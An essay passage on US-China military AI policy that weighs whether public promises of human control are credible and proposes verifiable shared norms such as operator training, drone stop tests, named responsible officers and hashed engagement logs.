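Sceptics say that declarations of human control are worthless because any government can make them, whatever it intends. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China's commanders really examine what their software recommends. Suppose also that China would certainly promise human control if they do, and would have a 90 per cent chance of promising it if they don't. The promise would then raise the rival's estimate only to 62.5 per cent (0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9)). The same reasoning applies to American promises.

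Defenders of public promises reply that others can invoke them later. Events in 2026 partly support this. Jiang Bin invoked human control to criticize American operations, and at the CCW conference American delegates cited the talks between Trump and Xi. But they were still reluctant to accept a binding treaty, so a promise can also help a government avoid a binding rule. Neither episode is known to have changed how a headquarters works.

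Invoking a promise works only if someone can find out that a government has broken it. If an army gains 10 points from breaking its word and would lose 40 if others exposed it, it will be tempted to cheat unless the chance of exposure is above 25 per cent. That chance is high for a drone that flies on for an hour after both governments have ordered a halt, because the drone is visible on radar. But the chance that a foreign government will learn that an officer took only two seconds to approve an action is close to zero. The defenders are therefore right about promises to stop a weapon, but their argument largely fails for promises that officers will think before they approve.

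Promises may matter more inside each government. An American official can quote the department's published rules when objecting to a rushed program. Xi has said publicly that AI must always stay under human control, so a PLA officer who wants more time for checking could quote him, which is much safer than criticising a superior. But the superior can reply that an officer's signature is human control, and outsiders would have trouble seeing whether quoting Xi ever worked.

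### Norms that both sides already support

Because exposure matters so much, the best candidates for shared norms are modest ones that leave evidence to inspect. Texts on both sides already support four such norms in some form.

| Norm | Chinese basis | American basis | Possible check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training for users | Training for weapon users and wider "personnel training" | Training under the directive and against automation bias | Exchange courses and observe an exercise |
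| A means to stop a system | Suspension "at any time" | Ability to deactivate, with limits on time and area | Demonstrate it on a test range, with jamming |
| A named responsible person | Humans bear final responsibility | Those who authorise or operate a weapon must take care | Give a name and a record after an incident |
| Testing before use | Tests according to risk | Tests before fielding a weapon | Compare methods and types of failure |

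Training is the easiest place to start because neither side would have to reveal a weapon. Each could show the other its course on the limits of command software, and later invite observers to an exercise in which instructors had planted a bad recommendation. If eight of ten officers caught it, the observers would learn more than they would from another declaration, although the officers would be handpicked and their performance might not be typical. Armies may also refuse to show how their commanders can be fooled, since an enemy could exploit that, but they could still agree on a method and run the exercise in private.

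The norm that people must be able to stop a system is the easiest to test. Observers could watch an operator recall a drone, then see what it does when its communications link is jammed. The second test matters more, because only the American rules cover a weapon that has lost its link. One successful test doesn't prove that every drone in service runs the same software. For a planning program, stopping means that the staff can carry on without it, which a headquarters could prove by switching the program off for an hour during an exercise.

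China's phrase refers to humans in general, a gap that could be closed by naming the person who approved an action. The name need not be public. After an incident, each government could tell the other that person's rank and post and share a record of what the software had shown and for how long. To make the record harder to forge, each army could calculate a short code, called a hash, from its daily log and give it to the other side. The other side could learn nothing useful about the log from a good hash, but changing a single word in the log would produce a different code. If an aircraft were lost on Tuesday, the army could release Tuesday's log, and the other side could check it against the code it already held.

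This would prevent anyone from rewriting the log after the event. It wouldn't prevent an army from keeping two logs, or show what an officer was thinking while the list was open. But a log showing 24 targets approved in two seconds would be strong evidence that nobody examined them. Both armies would probably resist releasing a complete day's log, so they might calculate a separate code for each engagement and release only the log of the engagement in dispute.

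Testing has the least settled meaning of the four. China's 2025 proposal was about military AI, while Bessent spoke of testing advanced models before release, which suggests commercial models. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since armies now build command tools on such models. The two sides could begin with failures that affect any army, such as flattery or an out-of-date map, and describe how they test for these without sharing the results. Once the two governments have decided who answers the September incident channel, it could carry warnings when one of these failures appears in service.
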